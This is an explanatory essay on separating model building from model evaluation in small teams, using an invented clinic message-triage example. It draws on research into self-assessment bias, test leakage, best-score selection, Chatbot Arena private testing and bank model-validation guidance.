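# Separating Model Building from Model Evaluation in Small Teams

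## What separation of duties means for a model team

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody approves their own work. It comes from bookkeeping, where the person who orders a payment does not approve it, and banks, software firms and government agencies later adopted it. In machine learning it applies mostly to testing. Someone trains a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, and someone must then test how well it works and decide whether to release it. A large company can give the testing to another department. In a team of one to ten people, the tester has often built the model too, and the results then tend to make it look better than it is, even when everyone is honest.

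### From payments to models

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies and writes their rules on internal control. Under its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

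David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied the rule to computing in a 1987 paper, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Their example is a purchase in four steps. One person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who does all four can order goods from a company that does not exist and pay it, though nothing arrives. The books still balance, so checking the sums will not reveal that the inventory on paper doesn't match the inventory in the warehouse.

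A test score can go wrong in the same way. Even without fraud, a correctly calculated score can fail to match how the model will perform in use when one person picks the test items, settles the doubtful cases and decides when to stop. Clark and Wilson, in a commentary that Katzke and Ruthberg also printed, noted that separation catches errors as well as fraud, and for models honest error is the main concern.

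Clark and Wilson's most basic rule for software was that whoever writes or certifies a procedure may not run it on live data. Testing has since become a separate duty. The federal security requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* lists programming and quality assurance among the functions that different people should perform.

When a team has too few people to make separation of duties practical, GAO tells managers to design other controls against the same risk, which accountants call compensating controls. NIST also distinguishes static separation, where one person can never hold two conflicting roles, from dynamic separation, which a system enforces at the moment of access, for instance by requiring a second person's consent. Dynamic separation looks more promising for a small team, since two colleagues can each build something and check the other's work.

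### Three people and 500 messages

Suppose an engineer, a nurse and a manager adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to sort a clinic's incoming patient messages by urgency. The manager chooses which of the clinic's old messages to request. The nurse writes the labelling guide and marks each message as urgent or not. The engineer sets aside 500 labelled messages for testing and trains the model on the rest.

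The team is invented, but real ones resemble it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* (2025), a team of three, Shifa, Ali and Foulger, compared language models on real outpatient messages from an Illinois health system.

Urgent messages are rare, so a test set of 500 contains few of them. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians judged 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and found a hazard in 165 (8.25%). At that rate, the team's 500 test messages would contain about 41 urgent ones. Each one the model misses lowers its sensitivity, the share of urgent messages it catches, by about 2.4 percentage points.

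### Evaluation, verification, validation and audit

Evaluation means measuring what a model does. The engineer runs the 500 messages through the model and finds that it flags 33 of the 41 urgent ones, a sensitivity of 80%.

Verification means checking a system against its written specification. If the clinic's contract requires one of two labels for every message within two seconds, the team can verify that without medical knowledge, and a model that labels every message "not urgent" would pass.

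Validation is judging, from the evaluation and other evidence, whether the model is fit for its intended use. This requires knowledge of the setting. A model that flags 33 of 41 emergencies may be good enough for a clinic where a nurse reads every message by evening anyway, but the eight it misses may rule it out for a clinic where unflagged messages wait three days.

An audit examines whether an organisation's claims or practices meet a stated standard, and it ends in a reported opinion. To test the team's claim of "80% on messages the model had never seen", an auditor might check the files for test messages that were also in the training data. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), weighs audits against self-assessment. Insiders have better access to the material and more mature methods, but they may be more forgiving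 than outsiders. NTIA wants both audits and self-assessment.

The terms for assessing a model are not used consistently. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on testing AI, evaluation is the umbrella term, with verification and validation as two kinds of it and testing as one method among many. NIST was still asking for comments on the definitions in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Machine-learning researchers also use "validation set" to mean data for tuning a model before the test, which has nothing to do with judging whether the model is fit for use. Basu and colleagues used 710 messages for this kind of tuning.

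### Where a builder can move the result

A builder is anyone who chose the data, design, training or prompts of the model under test. An evaluator is anyone who designs, runs, scores or interprets the test. At least eight decisions come between the finished model and the published number, and the team of three would probably divide them as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | How it can flatter the model |
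|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Engineer | Clear, typical messages replace the clinic's real mix |
| Metric | Engineer | The measure rewards what the model happens to do well |
| Baseline | Engineer | The model competes with a weak rival |
| Prompts and settings | Engineer | The team's own model gets weeks of tuning, the rival an afternoon |
| Stopping point | Engineer | Testing ends after the first good run |
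| Scoring of unclear cases | Nurse | A missed message becomes "not really urgent" |
| Exclusions | Engineer | Failures leave the test as bad data |
| What is reported | Manager, from the engineer's figures | The best run appears without the others |

The engineer makes six of the eight decisions. The nurse and the manager make the other two, but they are also builders, since the nurse labelled the training data and the manager chose which messages to obtain. NTIA wants auditors to ask, among other things, whether the system is reviewed internally by a decision-maker who has enough authority and is not directly involved in developing or operating it, and this team has no such person.

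The choice of metric shows most clearly how much each decision matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the language models that Basu and colleagues tested, found only 3 of the 165 hazards. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it classified correctly, was still 91.4% because most messages were harmless. A program that never flagged anything would reach 91.8%. A simple statistical classifier they also tested found 160 of the hazards but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was 16.5%. A builder can make Gemini look excellent by reporting only accuracy, or the classifier by reporting only sensitivity, the share of hazards found.

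Settings can matter as much. Basu and colleagues ran one controller, a program trained by trial and reward, at two operating points. It caught 4 hazards with 6 false alarms at one, and 154 hazards with 1,674 false alarms at the other. Its ability to tell hazards from harmless messages was the same at both. Changing a language model's input had smaller effects. Claude Opus 4.7 found 49 hazards under a prompt that told it to err towards escalation, and 36 when the researchers added eight labelled examples for each message. False alarms also fell, from 237 to 151, so which version did better depends on the metric.

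The choice of test items comes earlier and is harder to notice afterwards. Basu and colleagues also had physicians script 41 scenarios. Of these, 66% were hazards and 20% contained colloquialisms, compared with 8% and 59% of the real messages. The researchers also excluded messages that were purely about appointments, bills or refills, which is sensible for a study of clinical hazards, but a deployed tool might receive such messages every day. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, built a benchmark for ranking patient messages, partly from an online medical forum. They kept only posts where an expert's reply had at least five upvotes or several experts agreed. That filter makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the cases that a model would find difficult.

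A small test set is most vulnerable in its unclear cases, where relabeling a few messages can change the result. The team's model caught 33 of 41 urgent messages. Suppose the nurse reviews the eight misses, knowing that the model missed them, and decides that three were never urgent. The result becomes 33 of 38, or 87%, which now meets the clinic's 85% requirement. Each of the three decisions might be defensible, but the review was one-sided because nobody rechecked the 33 messages the model caught.

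There is also no outside authority to appeal to. Gatto and colleagues knew of no accepted urgency standard outside emergency medicine, so they devised a six-level scale with clinicians. The same team then chose the filters and metrics and trained its own models for the task. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label each message separately, settled disagreements by majority vote, and sent any that remained unresolved to a senior physician. The physicians' initial agreement on whether a message was hazardous was high but not complete, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

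*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) distinguishes whether a model is good enough from whether it is better than some alternative. Comparing a model with a baseline answers only the second question, and the answer depends on the baseline. Gatto and colleagues report that their trained models beat untrained ones of the same size by 15 and 16 points at sorting an inbox. This shows that the training helped, but leaves open whether a clinic should use the trained models. Even a strong baseline may not have had the same preparation as the model it is compared with. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their conventional classifiers had learned from labelled local messages while the large language models, in their basic form, had seen none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of tool from the effect of its preparation.

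The last two decisions, when to stop and what to report, determine how much of this a reader can discover. According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, one of the biggest causes of irreproducible evaluations is researchers not reporting their prompts and other parts of the procedure. Basu and colleagues fixed their thresholds before the test. They also disclosed that they had planned to compare six configurations and ended up with thirteen, which raised the number of pairwise comparisons from 15 to 78, so readers can allow for the extra comparisons. If the paper had presented only the best six configurations, nobody outside the team would have known about the other seven.

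If each of the eight decisions had only two reasonable options, the same model and messages could produce up to 256 different reports. A builder who sees results while making these decisions can drift towards a more flattering report through choices that each look fair.

### Five kinds of independence

"Independent testing" can mean at least five things. Independence of people means that someone other than a builder evaluates the model, as bank supervisors expect for the models banks use. Independence of knowledge means that the person judging lacks information that could bias the judgement, such as which model produced an answer; clinical trials call this blinding. Independence of data and timing means that the builders have not seen the test items and that the team fixed its plan before any results came in. Independence of method means that a second check works differently from the first,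 so it is less likely to repeat the same mistakes, an old concern in software verification. Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the result.

An evaluator can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. The physicians who labelled messages for Basu and colleagues did so as part of their salaried work for the clinical network that had received the messages. They therefore lacked financial independence, but they had independence of knowledge because they could not see any AI prediction or, on the first pass, one another's labels. A consultant hired by the three-person team could be new to the project but have already read the training data, seen every earlier score and heard which result the manager hopes for. That consultant would be a different person from the builders but would have little other independence, particularly if the next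 contract depended on a happy client.

Clark and Wilson recognized that separation can involve more than adding a second person. In the most primitive form, according to their commentary in Katzke and Ruthberg, two people perform the same operation, which leaves the method unchanged. A stronger form gives the people conflicting motives. Clark and Wilson also counted two distinct procedures as a kind of separation. For example, a firm may keep careful daily records and also balance its books once a year, so that an error or fraud has to get past both procedures. This last form doesn't strictly require a second person. The engineer could score the 500 messages and then check the model in a quite different way, although the same engineer would still be choosing both checks.

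A small team needs another person for two of the five kinds of independence. Independence of people requires one by definition, and independence of money requires someone whose pay does not depend on the model. A lone builder can still write down a test plan before looking at any results, or add a second method. Independence of knowledge is only partly possible alone, because the engineer cannot forget having trained the model, but a short script can shuffle the answers and hide which system wrote them. How much protection each of these measures gives, and whether several easy ones together can replace a missing colleague, depends first on how builders go wrong when they test their own work.

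## How builders misjudge their own models

Honest builders can overrate a model if they keep the best of many noisy scores, let information from the test leak into the model, set the test's rules after seeing results, or miss the same cases in testing that they missed in design. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) attribute most such behaviour to honest researchers interpreting ambiguity in their own favour.

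### Keeping the best of many scores

Suppose a model's true accuracy over all the messages a clinic might receive is 80%. Its score on 500 test messages will be higher or lower depending on which messages are in the test. The standard error, roughly the typical size of that difference, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500, or about 1.8 percentage points, so a score of 78% or 82% would not be unusual.

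A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high. But engineers usually test several versions, changing the prompt, the training settings or the mix of data, and keep the one that scores best. Suppose there are 20 versions, all truly 80% accurate. Their scores scatter around 80%, and the highest is highest only by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the winner's expected score is about 83.3%.

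In practice all 20 versions are tested on the same 500 messages, and a message that one version gets wrong will often be one that the others get wrong too, so their errors are correlated. Call the correlation ρ. A fraction ρ of the variance in each score's error is shared by all the versions, and the remaining 1 − ρ is separate. The shared part moves all 20 scores up or down together, so only the separate part affects which version scores highest. The standard error of the separate part is √(1 − ρ) times the original. At a correlation of 0.5 that factor is 0.71, and the expected excess falls from 3.3 points to 2.4.

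| Equally good versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, independent errors | Same, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |

Much of the damage comes early. Five tries already produce nearly half the excess of a hundred.

The problem is worse for rare cases. With about 41 urgent messages in the test, the standard error of the sensitivity is about 6 points. A version that truly catches 80% of urgent messages has roughly a one in four chance of catching at least 35 of the 41 by luck and meeting the clinic's 85% requirement. If the engineer tries five such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 78%, and with 20 versions it is nearly certain. Correlated errors lower these chances, but a team that keeps trying versions will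 probably find one that passes.

Versions usually differ in quality, and the one with the highest score tends to be a better model, so the engineer is right to ship it. The mistake is to quote the winning score as the model's accuracy. Testing the model on a fresh set of messages would avoid the bias that comes from picking the highest score, which is why teams have reason to keep a sealed test set. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) tried to measure this bias by running 124 variants of classifiers on gene-activity data. They randomly shuffled some of the data so that any apparent success on the shuffled data would come from luck and selection.

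### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the model or its builders before the test. Patients often write several times about the same complaint. If the engineer divides the clinic's messages at random, Monday's message about a swollen leg may end up in the training data and Wednesday's follow-up in the test. The model can then score well on the follow-up by recognising the patient. Leakage can also happen through the engineer. If the engineer reads the eight urgent messages the model missed and adds a line to the prompt to cover each, the score on the same 500 messages will improve even if the model handles new ones no better.

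Leakage and faulty scoring can inflate scores by a large amount. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) covers tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In five cases, it compares a score obtained through a shortcut with one obtained as the test's designers intended. The shortcuts raised scores by 0.447 to 1.00. In the mildest case, agents could find the research paper that a science question came from, and their score fell by 0.447 when the researchers removed that access. In the worst, the scoring software accepted an empty submission. The researchers could compute these gaps only where they had a defensible intended score, so the five cases show how severe leakage and faulty scoring can be, but not how common they are.

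Adding an outside evaluator does not by itself fix leakage. An evaluator who runs the same 500 messages will get the same inflated score, because the fault is in the data.

### Choices made after seeing results

The rule for excluding answers can determine a model's score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model, Gemma 4, had to match 1,000 descriptions of security flaws to standard category codes. The scoring program could find a code in only two of the answers, and both codes were correct. The model scored 100% if answers without a detectable code were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong.

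Excluding unreadable answers from the score can be reasonable, because it separates formatting problems from ignorance of the subject. But a team that sets this rule after reading the output already knows how each option will affect the score, which it wouldn't know if it had set the rule in advance.

Builders also check surprising results unevenly, much as the nurse rechecked only the model's misses. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* that authors are likely to look for a bug when their own method does badly, but may accept an equally bad result from a competitor. Errors don't always favour the author's own method, though. In one paper that Nießl and colleagues reran, a default setting in a software package had wrongly raised some competitors' scores, and the authors' own method did even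 better once the scores were corrected.

### Blind spots carried from design into test

If the clinic's team forgets that parents write on behalf of small children, it will probably collect no such messages for training or testing. The score may be correct for the kinds of message in the test, but it doesn't measure how the model handles messages from parents. Doubling the test set from the same source would make the team more confident without filling that gap.

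Builders can also have blind spots about routine data preparation. Nießl and colleagues examined PINSPlus, a method that sorts cancer patients into groups and succeeds if the groups differ in survival. On data its developers had prepared for ten types of cancer, PINSPlus found significant differences in nine. A rival team had prepared data on the same ten cancers from the same public archive differently, and on that data PINSPlus was among the three worst methods on the same measure. The developers may have done nothing wrong, but their preparation suited their method, and a test that used the same preparation could not show how much the method depended on it.

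Some builders also misreport their results deliberately. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) mentions authors who hide information or quietly cut corners in their evaluations. A reader who sees only the final number can seldom tell deliberate misreporting from an honest mistake.

### When other people repeat the comparison

Norel and colleagues, who work on computational biology, surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. None presented its method as good but second best. Most papers claiming the best performance used only one or two metrics, and when authors used more than two, most methods were not the best on all of them. *The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes the same pattern in a series of talks on matching short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first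 and a program called Bowtie second, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best.

These surveys show that authors nearly always rank their own methods best, which is suspicious, but they don't include independent tests of the same methods. The pattern may also arise because journals reject methods that perform worse than their rivals. Norel and colleagues blame referees and editorial policies that require authors to compare their own work with everyone else's.

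Buchka and colleagues compared how new methods performed in the papers that introduced them and in later papers by other researchers. The methods clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. Researchers who introduce a method B want it to beat an older method A, but those who later compare both with their own method C have no obvious stake in whether B beats A. Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs of methods that appeared in both kinds of paper. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, and 64.3% of 77 comparisons in papers by other researchers, with ties counting as half. When they counted separate experiments within papers instead, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%.

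The same pairs appear on both sides of the comparison, so the gap can't be explained by newer methods being better. That leaves 22 to 30 percentage points unexplained. The comparison has two important weaknesses. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from a method's own authors and expected those papers to favor the method, and a narrow win counted as much as a wide one.

Publication bias could in principle produce all 30 points. Suppose every author tests honestly and a new method has a 64.3% chance of winning any comparison. If a win is ten times as likely as a loss to be published, about 95% of the published introductions will report a win. A bias that strong is plausible in a field where Norel and colleagues could not find one paper about a runner-up. A small company may well introduce a similar bias if it drops the versions that lose and reports the one it ships.

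It is harder to rule out that builders get better results from their own method because they are more skilled at using it. In an experiment that bears on this, Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of methods, each pair built for the same task, and tested each method on the data, competitors and measures chosen in its rival's paper. Three of the four methods did worse than in their own papers. SFMEB, which looks for genes whose activity differs between two conditions, came first in 13 of the 15 settings from its own paper but last in 17 of the 24 from the paper on its rival, MBCdeg. MBCdeg lost to every competitor in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings.

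Changing the data sets caused most of the decline, and for these two methods changing the competitors made little difference. But Nießl and colleagues were not experts in any of the four methods. They chose the settings before seeing results, to avoid favouring any method, and each method's developers might have chosen better ones. Some tests also could not show a method's strengths. SFMEB, for example, does not need a delicate correction step that most rivals require. This is an advantage only on data where that step tends to go wrong, and the tests that Nießl and colleagues borrowed from the MBCdeg paper included no such data.

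Only NEMO, the rival of PINSPlus, held up. Its team evaluated it by reusing the design from their own earlier comparison study, which left them less room to fit the test to the method. That is encouraging for evaluation plans fixed in advance, but it is one case out of four.

Self-testing could account for at most 22 to 30 points in Buchka's comparison, and probably accounts for less. Its effect is unlikely to be zero, because a builder's preferences can influence the results in many ways. I would not trust a more exact figure. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, since Anne-Laure Boulesteix co-wrote both studies and the 2009 work on choosing among 124 variants.

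### The dispute over defect prediction

Software defect prediction uses measurements of program code to predict which parts contain bugs. *Researcher bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) pooled 600 results from 42 studies to see which factors were associated with better predictions. The research group accounted for 31% of the variance in performance, while the type of learning algorithm, which most of the studies were about, accounted for 1.3%.

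Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that research groups use different data and code measurements. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between group and type of code measurement was 0.65, and between group and data 0.56. When factors overlap this much, the analysis gives most of the shared variance to whichever factor the analyst enters first. The critics therefore looked only at results on data from Eclipse, a programming tool. In those results, the choice of code measurements explained a larger share of the variance than the group did (0.235 against 0.127, estimated in separate models).

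Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that the Eclipse subset held only 126 of the 600 results and 7 of the groups. They repeated the analysis on 351 results from NASA data, all of which used the same type of code measurement. The group accounted for 21.2% of the variance and the algorithm for 4.9%. In their own analysis of the Eclipse data, the group accounted for only 3.6%.

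The NASA result is hard to reconcile with the view that shared materials explain everything. Still, none of the 31% can be attributed to researchers testing their own work, because the analysis measured only how much groups' results differed. It did not check whether their scores were too high or whether they had invented the method they were testing. Differences in expertise would also produce different results, and Shepperd and colleagues concede that the research group may be a proxy for expertise.

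### Risk models in hospitals

Medical researchers often retest a published risk model on patients from elsewhere, which they call external validation. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the bad outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a review of 101 models, the median drop in c-statistic from development to external validation was 0.029. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.044 to a loss of 0.290.

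That drop does not measure the size of builders' bias. The developers themselves reported 22 of the 32 external validations, in the same papers as the models. New patients may also be harder to predict. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, describes the purpose of external validation as testing whether a model carries over to other data and populations, which is a different question from whether its builders were fair.

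Overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, also causes some of the drop. *Predicting recurrent atrial fibrillation after catheter ablation* reviewed models for a heart-rhythm disorder and found that developers' c-statistics were often higher than those in later validations. None of the development studies had done internal validation, a check for overfitting that uses the developers' own data and that a lone builder could have done.

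The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUC of 0.63, well short of strong discrimination and lower than earlier reports had suggested. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

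Whatever caused the shortfall, a hospital relying on the earlier figures would have misjudged how well its alarm worked. But results from outside tests of the same model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. If independent results can vary this much, a poor result at one hospital is weak evidence that the earlier testers were dishonest or careless.

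Part of the spread may come from differences in evaluation method. The model issues new predictions throughout a hospital stay, and an evaluator can judge each patient by the highest one or judge every prediction separately. Patients and hospital routines also differ. How much of the Epic gap comes from lack of independence is therefore unknown and can't be determined from the published AUCs.

Outside testing sometimes produces favorable results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied considerably between institutions and many alerts were false. The researchers advise each hospital to run its own validation.

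### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Among AI companies, the clearest case of keeping the best score comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

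To test how much repeated entries can help, the researchers submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* fairly points out that the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also rejects the paper's simulation, in which testing several versions raised the best score by up to 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of quality between versions arbitrarily. The simulation deserves little weight anyway, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In LMArena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points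 after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

The arithmetic for the clinic's 20 versions gives an independent check. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and we would expect the best of 27 equally good versions to score a little over 20 points too high. Errors on the Arena are closer to independent than on a fixed test, since different visitors vote on each version. Luck could therefore plausibly add 10 to 20 points, enough to pass several competitors. That gain comes entirely from the builder's freedom to choose which score counts. Any further gain would reflect real differences between versions, and LMArena is right that finding the better version is useful.

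The Arena's voters were strangers to the companies and did not know which model they were judging, so the Arena already had independence of people and much independence of knowledge. Companies could still enter dozens of versions and choose the best. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address this in its first reply, on social media. LMArena has since said that if a company tested more than 10 versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. The bonus from selection shrinks as fresh votes come in, and roughly half of it is left when a model has as many new votes as old ones.

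Singh and colleagues also tested how training on Arena data affects a model's performance. Raising the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling those on the Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on similar questions can greatly improve a test score, but the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

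Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

### Published scores for current models

For most current models, nobody outside the developer has checked the reported scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes scores for the most advanced models as mostly self-reported, with independent verification arriving weeks to months after release. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight reports, the developers had rerun competing models under the same conditions as their own, while in 22 they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports.

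Copying published scores is sometimes unavoidable, but a two-point lead may then come from a difference in test procedures. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) adds that developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own models look strong. When a developer gives no score on a widely used test, outsiders can't tell whether it never ran the test or withheld a disappointing result.

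*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

That disagreement is large, but it doesn't measure developers' bias, because the differences can run in either direction and different prompts or settings could cause them. When the researchers compared reports by developers and outsiders on the same results, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat a test and the developers none. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that about half of 12 threads on benchmarks also concerned trouble reproducing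 a published score. People who reproduce a score without difficulty have little reason to start a thread, so that proportion doesn't show how often published scores are wrong. Without the original settings, even a careful outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer overstated the result or the second test was set up differently.

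## Independent people reviewing the builder's work

An outsider who rechecks a published score often lacks the settings needed to repeat the test, but a colleague in the same organisation can usually get them by asking. US banks have relied on such colleagues for years. One group builds a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, and a second group looks for faults in it before the bank uses it to make lending decisions.

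The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, describes how independent review should work. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 with small changes, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains it in full.

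The 2011 guidance followed the financial crisis of 2008. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, banks had trusted models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and had not had those models challenged enough by independent people. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

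### How a bank validates a model

A model can harm a bank because it is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong job. Validators therefore check the intended use as well as the calculations. Both versions of the guidance divide validation into the same three components, and all three would apply to the clinic's message sorter with little change.

The first is conceptual soundness. Validators study the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and variables, and the tests the builders ran. They depend heavily on the builders' notes, which the FDIC wants to be detailed enough for someone who has never seen the model to understand. A validator at the clinic would ask where the training and test messages came from, and might soon notice that none came from parents. Rerunning the 500-message test could not reveal that.

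Validators also change the inputs slightly and see how much the output changes. Banks call this sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to sensitivity in the medical sense. If the sorter flags "chest pain since last night" but not "chest pain since yesterday evening", it is unstable, even if it scores well.

The clinic's team adapted an open-weight model and cannot inspect everything its developer did. Banks have the same problem with models they buy. The FDIC still expects them to validate their own use of these models, relying more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, which means comparing the model's output with another model's. Agreement between the two is evidence in the model's favour, but the FDIC warns banks not to be too reassured by it. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily miss the same messages.

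The second component, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used in development. Banks back-test value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading desk should rarely exceed. If the estimate is set at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If the model is correct and each day's result is independent of the others, seven or more such days would occur in only about one year in seventy. Validators also check whether these days cluster, since a model can produce the right number of them over a year and still fail whenever markets are in turmoil.

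Back-testing works much more slowly in a clinic. Suppose 41 of the first 500 messages after launch turn out to be urgent. A model that truly catches 80% of urgent messages will catch between 28 and 37 of those 41 about 95% of the time. A model that truly catches 87%, the figure the team reached by relabelling three misses, would typically catch 35 or 36, which is within that range. The clinic would need about 200 urgent messages, or some 2,400 messages in all, to have an 80% chance of telling the two models apart with a 5% significance test. Somebody would also have to read the messages the model did not flag to find out which were urgent.

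The FDIC does not accept a good result on held-back development data as a substitute for back-testing, so the clinic can't use the original 500 messages to establish how the model will do next winter. Until enough outcomes arrive, the reviewer has to rely more on conceptual soundness, and the clinic has to limit the damage from a wrong judgement. When a bank has too little data to validate a model before using it, the FDIC wants the bank to tell the model's users and add compensating controls. At the clinic, one such control would be a nurse who reads every message by evening.

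Ongoing monitoring, the third component, lasts as long as the model is in use. Validators check that the inputs are still accurate, that only approved people can change the code, and that customers or conditions have not changed in ways that affect the model. They also study overrides, cases where a user rejects the model's output. If the clinic's nurse keeps upgrading messages that the model classified as harmless, and is usually right, the model needs revision. A small team can collect this evidence with little extra work if it logs overrides from the first day.

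### Expertise, independence and standing

Supervisors use "effective challenge" to mean critical review by people who can find a model's faults and get the model changed. In 2011 they wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". In the 2026 version they list expertise, independence and organisational standing, which are nearly the same three things.

Each condition affects a different step in getting a fault fixed. The reviewer must find the fault and report it, and the organisation must then act on the report. The chance that a fault gets fixed is f × r × a, where f is the chance that the reviewer finds it, r the chance that the reviewer reports it once found, and a the chance that the organisation acts on the report. If the reviewer finds 80% of faults and reports 90% of those, and the organisation acts on 90% of the reports, about 65% of faults get fixed. If the organisation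 acts on only 20% of the reports, about 14% get fixed, and a reviewer who found every fault would raise that only to 18%.

These numbers are invented, and the three chances are not really separate. A reviewer who expects the team to ignore the report may stop looking hard, and one who worked alongside the builder may share the builder's blind spots. Still, multiplying the chances shows why supervisors ask for a combination of conditions, since a very good score on one cannot make up for a very bad score on another.

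The FDIC wants validators to have both technical skill and knowledge of the line of business that uses the model. For the clinic's sorter, that means machine learning and medical triage. Few people know both, so a team might need two part-time reviewers where a bank would look to one department.

The 2011 guidance generally calls for validators who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Although users suffer when a model fails, the FDIC observes that they seldom challenge errors that benefit them and look mainly at the parts of a model that affect their own results. For example, a clinic manager whose nurses save two hours a day because the sorter flags so few messages has little reason to ask whether it flags too few. The FDIC also suggests rewarding careful criticism by tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations.

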